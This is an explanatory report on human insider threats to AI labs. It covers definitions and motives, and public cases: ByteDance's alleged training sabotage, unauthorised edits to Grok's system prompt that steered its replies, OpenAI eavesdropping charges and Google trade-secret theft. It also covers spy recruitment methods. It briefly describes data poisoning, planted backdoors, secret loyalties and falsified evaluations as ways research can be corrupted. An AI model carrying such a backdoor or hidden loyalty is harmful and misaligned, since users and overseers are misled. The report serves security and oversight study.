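# Insider threats to AI research: employees who disrupt or manipulate experiments

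## What counts as an insider threat to AI research?

An insider threat to AI research is the danger that someone with trusted access to an AI developer's code, data or machines will use that access to harm the research. The harm may be obvious, such as a stopped experiment or a model that performs worse than it should. An insider can also falsify results, for instance by altering a test score that managers use to decide whether to release a product. Most insiders are employees, but contractors, interns and visiting researchers also count. They may act for a foreign state, under threat, out of conviction, or because they resent their employer.

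Governments developed the idea of an insider threat to deal with spies and leakers in their own agencies, and companies later adopted it. It needs some adjustment to fit a research laboratory, because the official terms deal mainly with secrets, money and equipment, while a laboratory's main product is knowledge about what works.

### Insiders and authorised access

The usual American definition comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, permission to use an organisation's resources or inside knowledge of them. Resources include staff, buildings, information, equipment and computer networks. An engineer who left last month and remembers the layout of the training system is therefore still an insider, as are a vendor's technician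 with a badge and a contractor with a login. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access, or their understanding of the organisation, to do harm. In the version that CISA applies to its own department, the person may do this harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

Authorised access is wider than a password. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, collect the definitions in US statutes and agency manuals, including the 2020 edition of CISA's guide to insider threats. They list access to information, buildings, equipment, networks and people, and add a "special understanding" of the organisation that would let someone exploit its weaknesses. At an AI lab that would take in a researcher who cannot touch the main training system but knows which test the managers look at before a release. (CISA revised the guide on September 9, 2026,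 with new material on remote work, on AI used to deceive people and on hostile departures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.)

Some sources define an insider by conduct or intent rather than by access alone. Until May 2023, the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's technical adviser on personnel security, used "insider" only for a person who exploited legitimate access or intended to. NPSA then adopted a definition based on access, partly because the old one didn't distinguish all trusted people from the few who become dangerous. The glossary of the US standards agency, NIST, gives one definition of each kind under *insider*. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) keeps the older sense, defining an insider as a person "who betrays trust by behaving in potentially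 harmful ways".

An insider here is a person with authorised access to an organisation's people, premises, systems or knowledge. Nearly all insiders in this sense are harmless, and the practical question is what a few of them could do and why they might. This definition suits a laboratory better than one that makes every insider a traitor, under which an employer has no insiders until somebody betrays it, and calling a colleague one is an accusation. An insider threat is the danger that insiders use their access to cause harm, knowingly or under pressure. This is narrower than CISA's usage and excludes honest mistakes. Both Pistillo and colleagues and Martin and Mercer argue that AI systems with their own access are now possible insiders too, but the insiders discussed here are people.

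### Four reasons to do harm, and carelessness

According to NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, an insider needs capability, opportunity, and a motive to do deliberate harm. Capability and opportunity depend largely on a person's skills and job. Insiders with the same job differ in their motives, and four motives matter most for AI research.

A coerced insider acts because somebody has threatened her, her family or her livelihood. An ideologically opposed insider believes the lab's work is dangerous or wrong and tries to hinder it. A state-recruited insider serves a foreign government, for money or out of loyalty. An aggrieved insider wants revenge on the employer, and CISA lists missed promotions, missed bonuses and dismissal as typical causes.

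People who serve an outside party also differ in how they came to do so. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) divides insiders who spy into volunteers, people "recruited in place" and people "dispatched" by a foreign service. Saboteurs can be divided the same way. A self-starter decides to act without being approached, as most opposed and aggrieved insiders presumably do. A recruited insider is already an employee when an outside party wins them over, and a placed insider takes the job to serve that party.

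An insider may fit more than one label. A state can recruit an employee by threatening them, which makes its agent coerced as well, and a recruiter will look for someone who already holds a grudge. The labels are still useful because an employer would need different measures to prevent harm in each case. A coerced employee needs a safe way to report the threat, but providing one would do nothing about a placed insider.

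CISA describes intentional threats as acts "for personal benefit or to act on a personal grievance". This covers people who take bribes or hold grudges, but does not obviously cover someone who acts from principle or fear. Practitioners do mention fear. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that an insider may be "compromised, coerced, or completely unaware that they are helping an attacker".

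That last possibility belongs to the careless insider, who should be kept separate from the other four types. Carelessness is probably the most common source of trouble. Carl Windsor, head of information security at Fortinet, tells SecureWorld that most loss of data through insiders comes from routine negligence rather than dramatic sabotage. In AI research, the better test of carelessness is whether insiders know what they are doing. A researcher who mistypes a setting and wastes a week of computing is careless, but one who enters the same wrong setting on purpose is not, whatever she feels about her employer. The usual test is malice. *Categories of Insider Threats*, a paper from INSA, an American association of intelligence contractors and officials, defines the unintentional insider as one who causes harm "without malicious intent". That definition could also cover a coerced engineer,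 who has no malice, or an opposed one, who may think he is saving lives, even though both know what they are doing.

It is hard to say how common each kind of deliberate insider is. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) counts 157 insiders whom outsiders had recruited or induced, 14.0% of its cases, and only 51, or 4.6%, who showed signs of disgruntlement. NPSA reports an element of disaffection in "many" of the cases in its own study, ranging from the main reason for the act to a lack of commitment to the employer. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of disaffection. Neither source gives a rate for AI labs. Frequency is also a poor guide to damage, since Martin and Mercer judge that the insiders who could do the most harm are those whom a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs.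 These insiders have the outsider's resources as well as their own access.

### How a lab produces a model

What these people could damage depends on how the research is done. The main case is research on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants.

Work starts with small experiments because trying each idea at full size would cost far too much. To test whether a different mix of training text would help, for example, a researcher trains two small models that differ only in the mix and compares them. A lab makes many such comparisons, and the winning ideas shape the design of the large model. Meanwhile, engineers prepare the data by collecting text, code and images, removing duplicates and junk, filtering out what they do not want the model to learn, and setting the proportions.

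The next stage is pre-training. The model begins as an enormous set of random numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. Given a stretch of text, the model predicts what follows, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. The computers repeat this over trillions of fragments of text, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. This whole process is called a training run. Because chips fail and runs go wrong, the software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from which engineers can resume the run.

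After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the lab trains it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. This teaches it to follow instructions, carry out longer tasks, and decline certain requests.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations resemble school exams in mathematics or programming. Others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, or for a tendency to deceive the user. Labs evaluate checkpoints during training as well as the finished model. Finally, senior staff look at the results and decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

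In practice, teams often repeat stages, and they start small experiments for the next model while still testing the current one. At every stage, people rely on work they did not do themselves. The pre-training team builds on comparisons that other researchers ran months before, and the executives who decide on a release have rarely run the tests. A false result from an early experiment can therefore pass through several teams before anyone has a reason to check it.

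### Theft, corruption and disruption

Security specialists sort harms by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these three properties to AI. Confidentiality means that secret information stays secret. An employee who copies the model weights for a competitor violates it. Integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted. An employee violates it by data poisoning, which means adding material to the training data to change what the model learns. This can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Availability means that systems work when people need them. An employee who deletes a training run's checkpoints violates it, because the run then has to start again if it breaks down.

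Employees who disrupt or manipulate research mainly threaten its integrity and availability, but most public discussion concerns theft, which is a breach of confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne note that a report on securing model weights from the research institute RAND provides a threat model and a defensive framework for confidentiality, and that integrity has no equivalent. They have an interest in finding integrity neglected because they argue for more work on it, but older examples of insider risk in government show a similar focus on confidentiality. Pistillo and colleagues illustrate that risk with six well-known Americans, including Edward Snowden and Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign power. Five of the six cases involve classified information. Only the case of Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied others administrative control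 over parts of San Francisco's city network, resembles disruption.

Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about availability. They argue that companies already have strong reasons to prevent outages, which cost revenue and annoy customers. This holds for a service that customers use, but it is less convincing for research, where a training run can stall for a week without any customer noticing. A lab would still want to avoid the delay, but it would lack the quick, public signal that a service outage produces.

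Their terms also differ slightly from those used here. They use "model sabotage" to mean making a model less capable, and "model subversion" to mean making it serve the attacker, whether through a political slant, a backdoor or a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve one party's interests across many situations). Both terms describe what happens to a model, but an insider can also harm research without altering any model, by spoiling an experiment or misreporting it.

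### Sabotage, leaks and protest

In research, sabotage needs a wider definition: deliberately stopping, slowing or degrading work or systems, for example by making a training run fail. Manipulation is deliberately altering data, experiments or reports so that others draw a wrong conclusion, as when a researcher changes the scores in a comparison to make the worse method win. The official lists clearly cover sabotage, but they hardly cover manipulation such as falsifying an experiment, which leaves the machines running and no money missing. CISA describes sabotage as harm to physical or virtual infrastructure, and its examples are damaged facilities, contaminated clean rooms and deleted code. NPSA has a category called "process corruption", but says this is most often fraud, such as embezzlement.

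Employees can also go against an employer's wishes by leaking, whistleblowing, protesting or resigning, none of which is sabotage or manipulation. Leaking is disclosing confidential information without permission, as when an engineer sends a journalist the plans for an unreleased model. Whistleblowing is disclosing information to expose wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. For example, an employee might tell a regulator that the company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. The law protects only some of these reports. Staff might protest openly by signing a public letter against a military contract, and a researcher who has lost confidence in the company's safety policy might resign and say why.

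CISA lists leaking alongside sabotage among the harms an insider may do, which makes sense for an intelligence agency because secrecy is a large part of what it has to protect. A lab that copied the list uncritically would treat whistleblowers and saboteurs as one problem, although their acts affect the research differently. A leak doesn't change the training data or make the test results less accurate, so it doesn't mislead colleagues who rely on them. Protest and resignation can slow a lab, perhaps more than a spoiled experiment would, but managers know what they have lost and can respond, whereas covert sabotage works only as long as they don't know about it.

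Work that people do badly on purpose is the hardest case to classify. An employee who joins a project, claims to be trying and secretly makes it fail is committing sabotage, while one who openly refuses to join is protesting, even if the project loses the same number of weeks either way.

An employee who manipulates research is an insider threat even if the motive is good. Suppose that a researcher who runs evaluations becomes convinced that a new model is too dangerous to release. She would be a whistleblower if she took the true results to a regulator, but she would be manipulating the research if she altered the results to make the model look more dangerous than the tests showed. This would be manipulation even if she turned out to be right about the model, because everyone who read her report would be making decisions based on false evidence. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the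 official definitions also cover harm by an insider who believes that the action is righteous.

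## What have insiders at AI companies done so far?

Most public information about insiders acting against AI developers comes from incidents at four companies. ByteDance alleges that an intern sabotaged a model's training in 2024. xAI reported two unauthorised changes to its chatbot's instructions in 2025. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with bugging an executive conference room. Only the Google case has reached a verdict, and information about the other three comes largely from companies and prosecutors. The ByteDance intern and the OpenAI engineer deny wrongdoing.

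### Tampering with model training at ByteDance

The closest public example of an insider sabotaging AI research comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance alleges that a doctoral intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 and disrupted the training of a model. According to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, the work was a research project in the company's commercialisation technology team. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 and by late November had sued him in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, name him as Tian Keyu.

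In an internal disciplinary notice, ByteDance said Tian was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. Press reports don't specify the resources. Computing time is a likely candidate, because researchers who have to wait for chips fall behind their colleagues. If the company is right, Tian had a grievance and acted on his own initiative, since ByteDance does not claim that an outside party prompted him. ByteDance's account also implies that, even as an intern, he could alter code that his team's training jobs depended on.

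In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 graphics processing units (the chips used to train models) and had cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a training task, but called the figures "seriously exaggerated". It also said the tampering had not affected its official projects or other business. It is suing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode reports that legal experts thought the sum was consistent with direct losses such as wasted computing.

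Neither the rumoured figure nor the damages claim is an independent measurement. ByteDance had reason to play down a security failure in public, but also to seek as much as it could prove in court. The 8 million yuan is therefore best read as the direct loss that ByteDance thought it could document. It probably leaves out losses that are hard to document, such as the weeks that colleagues spend looking for a fault in their own work.

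Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation, according to an unnamed internal source quoted in the Chinese newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*. Chen reports that ByteDance went to court because of these denials, after reporting Tian to his university and to two Chinese industry associations concerned with business integrity and fraud. Tian did not immediately answer emails from Reuters. The court agreed to hear the case, but no judgment appears to have become public since. The press accounts do not explain how ByteDance traced the disruption to Tian, so outsiders cannot judge how strong its evidence is.

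### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, makes a chatbot called Grok. Like other chatbots, Grok works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer supplies along with each conversation. Changing the prompt changes the chatbot's behaviour almost at once, with no new training, so a person who can edit it has a great deal of influence for very little effort.

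In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation because they thought it would help. He added that the employee had worked at OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that the company had reversed the change.

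Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, bypassing the company's review process, and had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or give a motive. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

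These explanations are xAI's own, and no court or outside investigator has tested them. A company embarrassed by its product has an obvious interest in blaming one person's unauthorised act. Even if the explanations are accurate, the February change is a doubtful example of an insider threat, because the employee meant to improve the product. The May change looks more like manipulation, since somebody deliberately steered what Grok told its users. But it affected a released product rather than an experiment, and users noticed it quickly because the odd replies appeared in public. If a researcher made a comparable change to an internal evaluation, far fewer people would see the results, and most of them would have no reason to suspect anything.

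### A recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on October 9, 2026, and the company dismissed him the same day. He had worked there since July 2025. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) accuses him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about September 28. Staff found it plugged into the back of a television two days later, during what *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026) calls a routine sweep. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room or join the meetings.

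The room had no camera in late September, so nobody filmed the installation. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) describes the evidence that prosecutors offered instead. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room. Prosecutors also say that he used a company productivity tool to look up where the leadership met, and that someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about building and concealing a recording device. OpenAI put a camera in the room after the discovery, and prosecutors say it filmed him checking behind the television on October 5. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended, according to the National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Some later coverage, including a photograph caption in KQED's *Federal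 Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, says the October 5 footage shows him planting the recorder. That doesn't fit the complaint, since staff had found the recorder on September 30.

At first, investigators found little sign that he had obtained anything. OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card and announced that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. In mid-October, Forlini reported that neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak.

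The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* describes a November 23 court filing that added to the allegations. Prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September 2026. Many of these recordings included discussion of "what may be trade secrets". He had allegedly sorted the files by date, used AI to transcribe some of them and uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox, an online storage service. His phone held a photograph of what appeared to be a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

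If those dates are right, a recorder installed on September 28 could not have made most of the recordings. Either he had recorded meetings in some other way or there were more devices. In October, prosecutors had already said that his phone contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Storing the recordings on Dropbox does not mean he gave them to anyone, and prosecutors have not publicly identified anyone who received them.

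#### The Saudi contacts

The case is politically significant because of Alfozan's relationship with Saudi Arabia. In their October memorandum, prosecutors wrote that he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, most recently on October 5. They say the royal told him about a new Saudi AI initiative and urged him to come home and join it. Alfozan agreed, prosecutors say, but would not leave until his OpenAI stock vested. CBS News puts his pay at $385,000 a year, with an equity grant of $2.2 million when he joined. He held a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12. After his arrest, his wife and infant son flew out on tickets that a Saudi military official had allegedly bought. *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), from the small local outlet Focal News, adds that he was also in contact with representatives of the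 Saudi communications ministry.

These contacts are consistent with either a recruited insider or an expatriate engineer whose home country wanted to hire him. Governments building an AI industry openly try to hire engineers like him, though a job offer can also be the first step in recruiting an insider. The messages would be much stronger evidence of recruitment if they contained a request for information or a reference to the recordings, but no published account mentions either. According to the National Herald, the complaint does not establish that the Saudi government directed or took part in the alleged bugging.

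#### One charge, and a dispute over bail

The indictment of October 27 covers only the interception of oral communications, with no count of trade-secret theft or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* points out. The US attorney in San Francisco used much broader language when the Justice Department announced the arrest, speaking of people "who seek to steal our technology". The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the National Herald. Prosecutors say they are still investigating, so they may add charges.

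Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. William Pernik, who represented him in October, called the allegations "wholly out of character", said that the family had booked its flight before the search and arrest, and asked the public not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality. In a November 20 filing, the defence argued that Alfozan had "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone. In asking for his release, his lawyer David Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report. The government's filing about the audio files was partly a response to that request. The defence has not yet publicly explained the recordings in detail.

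Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail, refusing a bail offer on October 19 that included Alfozan's own assets and the backing of the Saudi consulate, as EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026) reports. The Saudi support worked against the request because Tse was concerned that a government with "possibly limitless" funds might cover Alfozan's losses if he fled, which would weaken his financial reason to return to court. In November a second judge, Vince Chhabria, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless prosecutors disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge.

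Tse approved Alfozan's release on November 24 on a $1 million bond, and Rizk expected his client to wear an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and the court set a hearing for the afternoon of December 3. He was still free on bond at the start of that day. The bail rulings concern the risk that he would flee, so they are poor evidence of guilt or innocence. Nobody accuses him of altering any code, data or experiment, so even if prosecutors prove every allegation, he will have spied on OpenAI without damaging its research.

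### Trade secrets from Google

Linwei Ding's case is the best established of the four because prosecutors had to prove it at trial. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to help develop the software in its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarises the March 2024 indictment, his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the models that ran on them. He copied files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022, until May 2, 2023.

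The indictment listed more than 500 files. By the trial the number had risen to more than 1,000, according to *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026). The files described the computing systems on which Google trains and runs large models, including its own AI chips (tensor processing units) and the networks that connect them. Prosecutors argued that the files would have let Ding skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer.

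Ding pursued a second career in China while he still worked at Google. In June 2022 he received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. That autumn he travelled to China, where he stayed about five months and joined meetings to raise money for the start-up. By May 2023 he had founded his own AI company. A document about that company mentioned Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding had begun copying files about three weeks before the June 2022 emails, so it is unclear whether the start-up's offer prompted him or he had already decided to take them.

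The copying went on for almost a year before Google noticed anomalous activity and told the authorities. In December 2023, according to the indictment, a colleague used Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building while Ding was in China. McConnell, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, says such theft can continue for months because the employee uses ordinary credentials and approved tools.

On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. McConnell notes that economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign government, so the verdict is stronger evidence of a link to a state than anything in the other cases. But it does not establish that China recruited or instructed him, and when he was arrested the US attorney described him as working "to enrich himself and two companies" in China. McConnell's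 March 2026 article reports no sentence. The original theft counts each carried up to ten years in prison.

Ding might also have been able to disrupt computing jobs, because he helped write software for the platform that assigns work to chips. He had good reason not to, since a disruption would have drawn attention to him while he was still copying files. McConnell mentions another indictment over an alleged insider scheme at Google, *United States v. Ghandali*, in which the company again noticed suspicious activity and reported it.

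### No proven case of state-directed sabotage

No publicly known case proves that a government directed an insider to sabotage an AI experiment, because none has evidence both of damage to the research and of a state asking for it. ByteDance alleges damage but blames a quarrel over resources. US prosecutors describe contacts between Alfozan and Saudi officials but accuse him of listening to meetings. Ding copied files, and the jury found that he meant to help a foreign government.

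The public cases also include no researcher who falsified an experiment or evaluation to mislead an AI company's managers. None of the four clearly involves coercion or a principled objection to AI. Anyone studying how such insiders behave has to rely on other industries, older cases of espionage and sabotage, or reasoning about what a person in a given job could do.

### Why public cases undercount

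The known incidents occurred at four companies over about four years, but there may be others, since companies have little reason to disclose them. Disclosing sabotage would reveal to customers and investors that a company's controls failed, and it may also show other potential saboteurs a weakness to exploit. A company can avoid these risks by quietly dismissing the employee, who doesn't want publicity either.

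ByteDance, for example, dismissed its intern in August 2024 but did not confirm this publicly until October, when it wanted to correct rumours that had spread. Its account of his motive became known through an internal notice. The incident might well have stayed private if colleagues had kept quiet and the intern had admitted the act and accepted his dismissal.

Companies must also notice an act before anyone can report it, and some acts are far easier to notice than others. Alfozan allegedly left a physical object in a room that security staff searched. Ding's copying left a record of file transfers, and Grok's strange replies were public. A sabotaged training run may leave no such clear sign, because runs often fail for innocent reasons and engineers normally look for a bug before they suspect sabotage. An altered test result can be even harder to notice if it matches what people expected.

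The law further biases the known cases towards theft. American prosecutors treat the theft of advanced technology as a national-security priority, and McConnell reports that the Justice Department encourages companies to report it. Going to court can also help a company that has lost trade secrets by punishing the thief and discouraging competitors from using the material. A public case offers less to a company that has lost two weeks of computing, even if it can prove that the loss was deliberate.

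The effect on the statistics could be large. In a hypothetical example, insiders at AI companies commit ten thefts and ten acts of sabotage, and half of the thefts but only one act of sabotage become public. Theft would then appear five times as common as sabotage, even though the two were equally frequent. Nobody knows what share of either becomes public, so researchers cannot use the public cases to estimate how often either occurs or to compare the two reliably.

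Sabotage of AI research may be rare even though the list of known cases is incomplete, and some of the public allegations may prove false. The known cases are better evidence of what is possible than of how often sabotage happens. If ByteDance's account is correct, a junior insider with an ordinary grievance can disrupt model training for weeks.

The table sorts the cases by the type of act, with each company's two or more incidents under one heading where they belong together.

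| Type of act | Company and person | What happened, or allegedly happened | How it came to light | Standing of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | ByteDance, Tian Keyu | Tampering with code for model training, June and July 2024 | ByteDance investigated; the public learned through rumours | Company's allegation; Tian denies it; court accepted the suit in 2024 |
| Manipulation (of a product) | xAI, unnamed | Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions, February and May 2025 | Users noticed the instructions or the odd replies | Company's explanation, with no outside test; the February employee reportedly meant to help |
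| Eavesdropping | OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan | Hidden recorder in an executive room and recordings of meetings, September 2026 | Security staff found the device | One charge of interception; not-guilty plea; free on bond at the start of December 3, 2026 |
| Theft | Google, Linwei Ding | Copying of files about AI computing systems, May 2022 to May 2023 | Google noticed anomalous activity | Convicted on January 29, 2026 |

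## How are employees recruited, placed or coerced by outsiders?

An outside party that wants an insider at an AI lab can recruit a current employee, send its own person to apply for a job, or coerce an employee with threats. There are too few public cases at AI companies to show how often any of this happens. Espionage provides better evidence, because intelligence officers have written about their methods and researchers have studied spies who were caught. Most of those spies passed on secrets, but a recruiter who wanted someone to spoil an experiment would have to find and persuade an employee in much the same way.

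### The recruitment cycle

Randy Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, explains how the agency's officers recruit. The recruiter is called a case officer, and the person who agrees to help is called an agent. Recruitment follows a six-step cycle.

An intelligence officer begins by spotting, which means looking for people who could supply what analysts or policymakers want. An outsider targeting an AI lab could do much of this from public sources. Researchers publish papers under their own names, speak at conferences and list their employers on LinkedIn, so the outsider can often work out who trains the models and who tests them without contacting anybody.

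The officer next assesses the person, checking whether their job gives the right access and starting to form a view of their motives, weaknesses and temperament. An engineer who is unknown outside the company but maintains the software for training runs may be more useful than a well-known scientist.

The officer then develops a relationship to test these first impressions and to see how the person responds to small requests. Burkett says an officer often starts by doing a favour, such as helping with a visa. A typical early request is for something dull but not public, such as an internal telephone directory. Someone who has handed over one document finds it harder to refuse the next request, because people like to think they behave consistently. At this stage, an employee may believe she has simply made a friend in the industry. This is also the last stage at which she could report the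 contact without admitting to anything serious.

Recruitment happens when the officer asks for secret cooperation and the person accepts. The officer then handles the agent by meeting them, setting tasks, collecting the results and training them to be careful. The agent must do their ordinary job well enough to keep their access while also doing the secret one. Burkett writes that many agents burn out, break down or start making mistakes. Finally, the officer passes the agent to a colleague or ends the relationship.

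Managing a recruit over time might matter less for sabotage than for spying. A spy may supply secrets for years, whereas an employee who agreed to damage one training run might act only once. The recruiter would then need much less loyalty and stamina from the employee, and security staff would have fewer meetings and messages to notice.

### Why people agree

Case officers traditionally explain spying with the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. The emphasis on money is fairly recent. In instructions quoted by Burkett, the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, told recruiters in capital letters not to try to buy people. By the Cold War, money had become the first explanation officers thought of.

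Each part of the MICE acronym has well-known examples. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years out of conviction and took no salary. Burkett includes the wish for revenge under ego, as with an officer whose superiors passed him over for promotion. But he argues that MICE explains only superficially why people spy, and his main example is Aldrich Ames.

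In 1985 Ames, a CIA officer facing bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000, intending to do it once. Victor Cherkashin, the embassy's head of counterintelligence, paid him without threatening him. He told Ames that the KGB's one concern was his safety, and that it could protect him only if it knew who might inform the CIA about him. Ames wrote out a list of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He had gone to the embassy for money, but he apparently gave up the list because Cherkashin seemed to be on his side. This account comes from Cherkashin's memoir, so he may have exaggerated his skill.

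Burkett also thinks that MICE leads officers to manage agents badly. Officers who see their agents as a collection of weaknesses try to control them, for instance by withholding money, and a committed agent who feels like hired help becomes unreliable. Burkett would replace MICE with six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People tend to return favours (reciprocation), defer to those who seem important (authority), want what may soon be unavailable (scarcity), act in line with what they have already said (commitment and consistency), agree with people they like (liking), and take their cue from what others do (social proof).

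Burkett supports his case with anecdotes from espionage and experiments on everyday persuasion. He does not compare agents recruited under the two approaches, so he cannot show that his works better than MICE. MICE concerns why someone might be willing to spy, while Cialdini's principles concern how a recruiter gets them to agree, so a person with a motive such as debt can still need persuading.

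Motives are hard to classify even in famous cases. Burkett treats Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and British intelligence, as an ideological agent. Other writers attribute his decision to a promotion he felt he had unfairly lost, and both explanations could be right. An employer who looks only for debts and embarrassing secrets would also overlook a contented employee who owes a friendly stranger several favours.

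### A paid insider at Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo's case shows that a foreign government can buy the help of an employee at an American technology company. Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, which gave him legitimate contact with prominent Saudis. In late 2014 a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch at a meeting in London. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished in October 2026, prosecutors said at his trial that he had passed on private information about users connected with critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in 2022, and the court sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

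Abouammo's case closely fits the recruitment cycle, since his work brought him to the official's attention and he received a present before most of the money. US prosecutors also charged a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, with looking up thousands of accounts for Saudi Arabia, but he left the United States before they could arrest him. Both men could obtain information that the Saudi government wanted about its critics. Neither case involved tampering with the product, so the conviction shows that states recruit technology workers, but not that they recruit them for sabotage.

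Some recruits give outside attackers access to their employer's systems. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) reports that the United States indicted ten Chinese intelligence officers and hackers for allegedly stealing airline engine technology from French and American companies between 2010 and 2015. The Justice Department said the officers had recruited insiders as well as hackers. *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, by CPNI, the predecessor of NPSA, mentions cases in several infrastructure sectors in which employees used USB sticks to install malicious software that then communicated with an outside attacker. Such an insider doesn't need to understand machine learning, so researchers are not the only employees worth recruiting at a lab.

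### How outsiders approach AI staff

OpenAI trains its employees to recognise a recruiter early. In one scenario that Mint describes, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, keeps turning up, and asks about work during small talk. The company also warns that outsiders may offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or try to seduce staff. Trainers illustrate seduction with a story about an American diplomat in Russia. A foreign service sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, and when he declined, it sent a redheaded woman and then a young man. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

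These are training scenarios, and nobody has said publicly that the playground approach happened to a real employee. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90% certain that spies have infiltrated the big labs. After Alfozan's arrest, the security consultant Randy Watt told the Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". Neither man offers evidence for his number in these reports, and Watt's firm sells security assessments.

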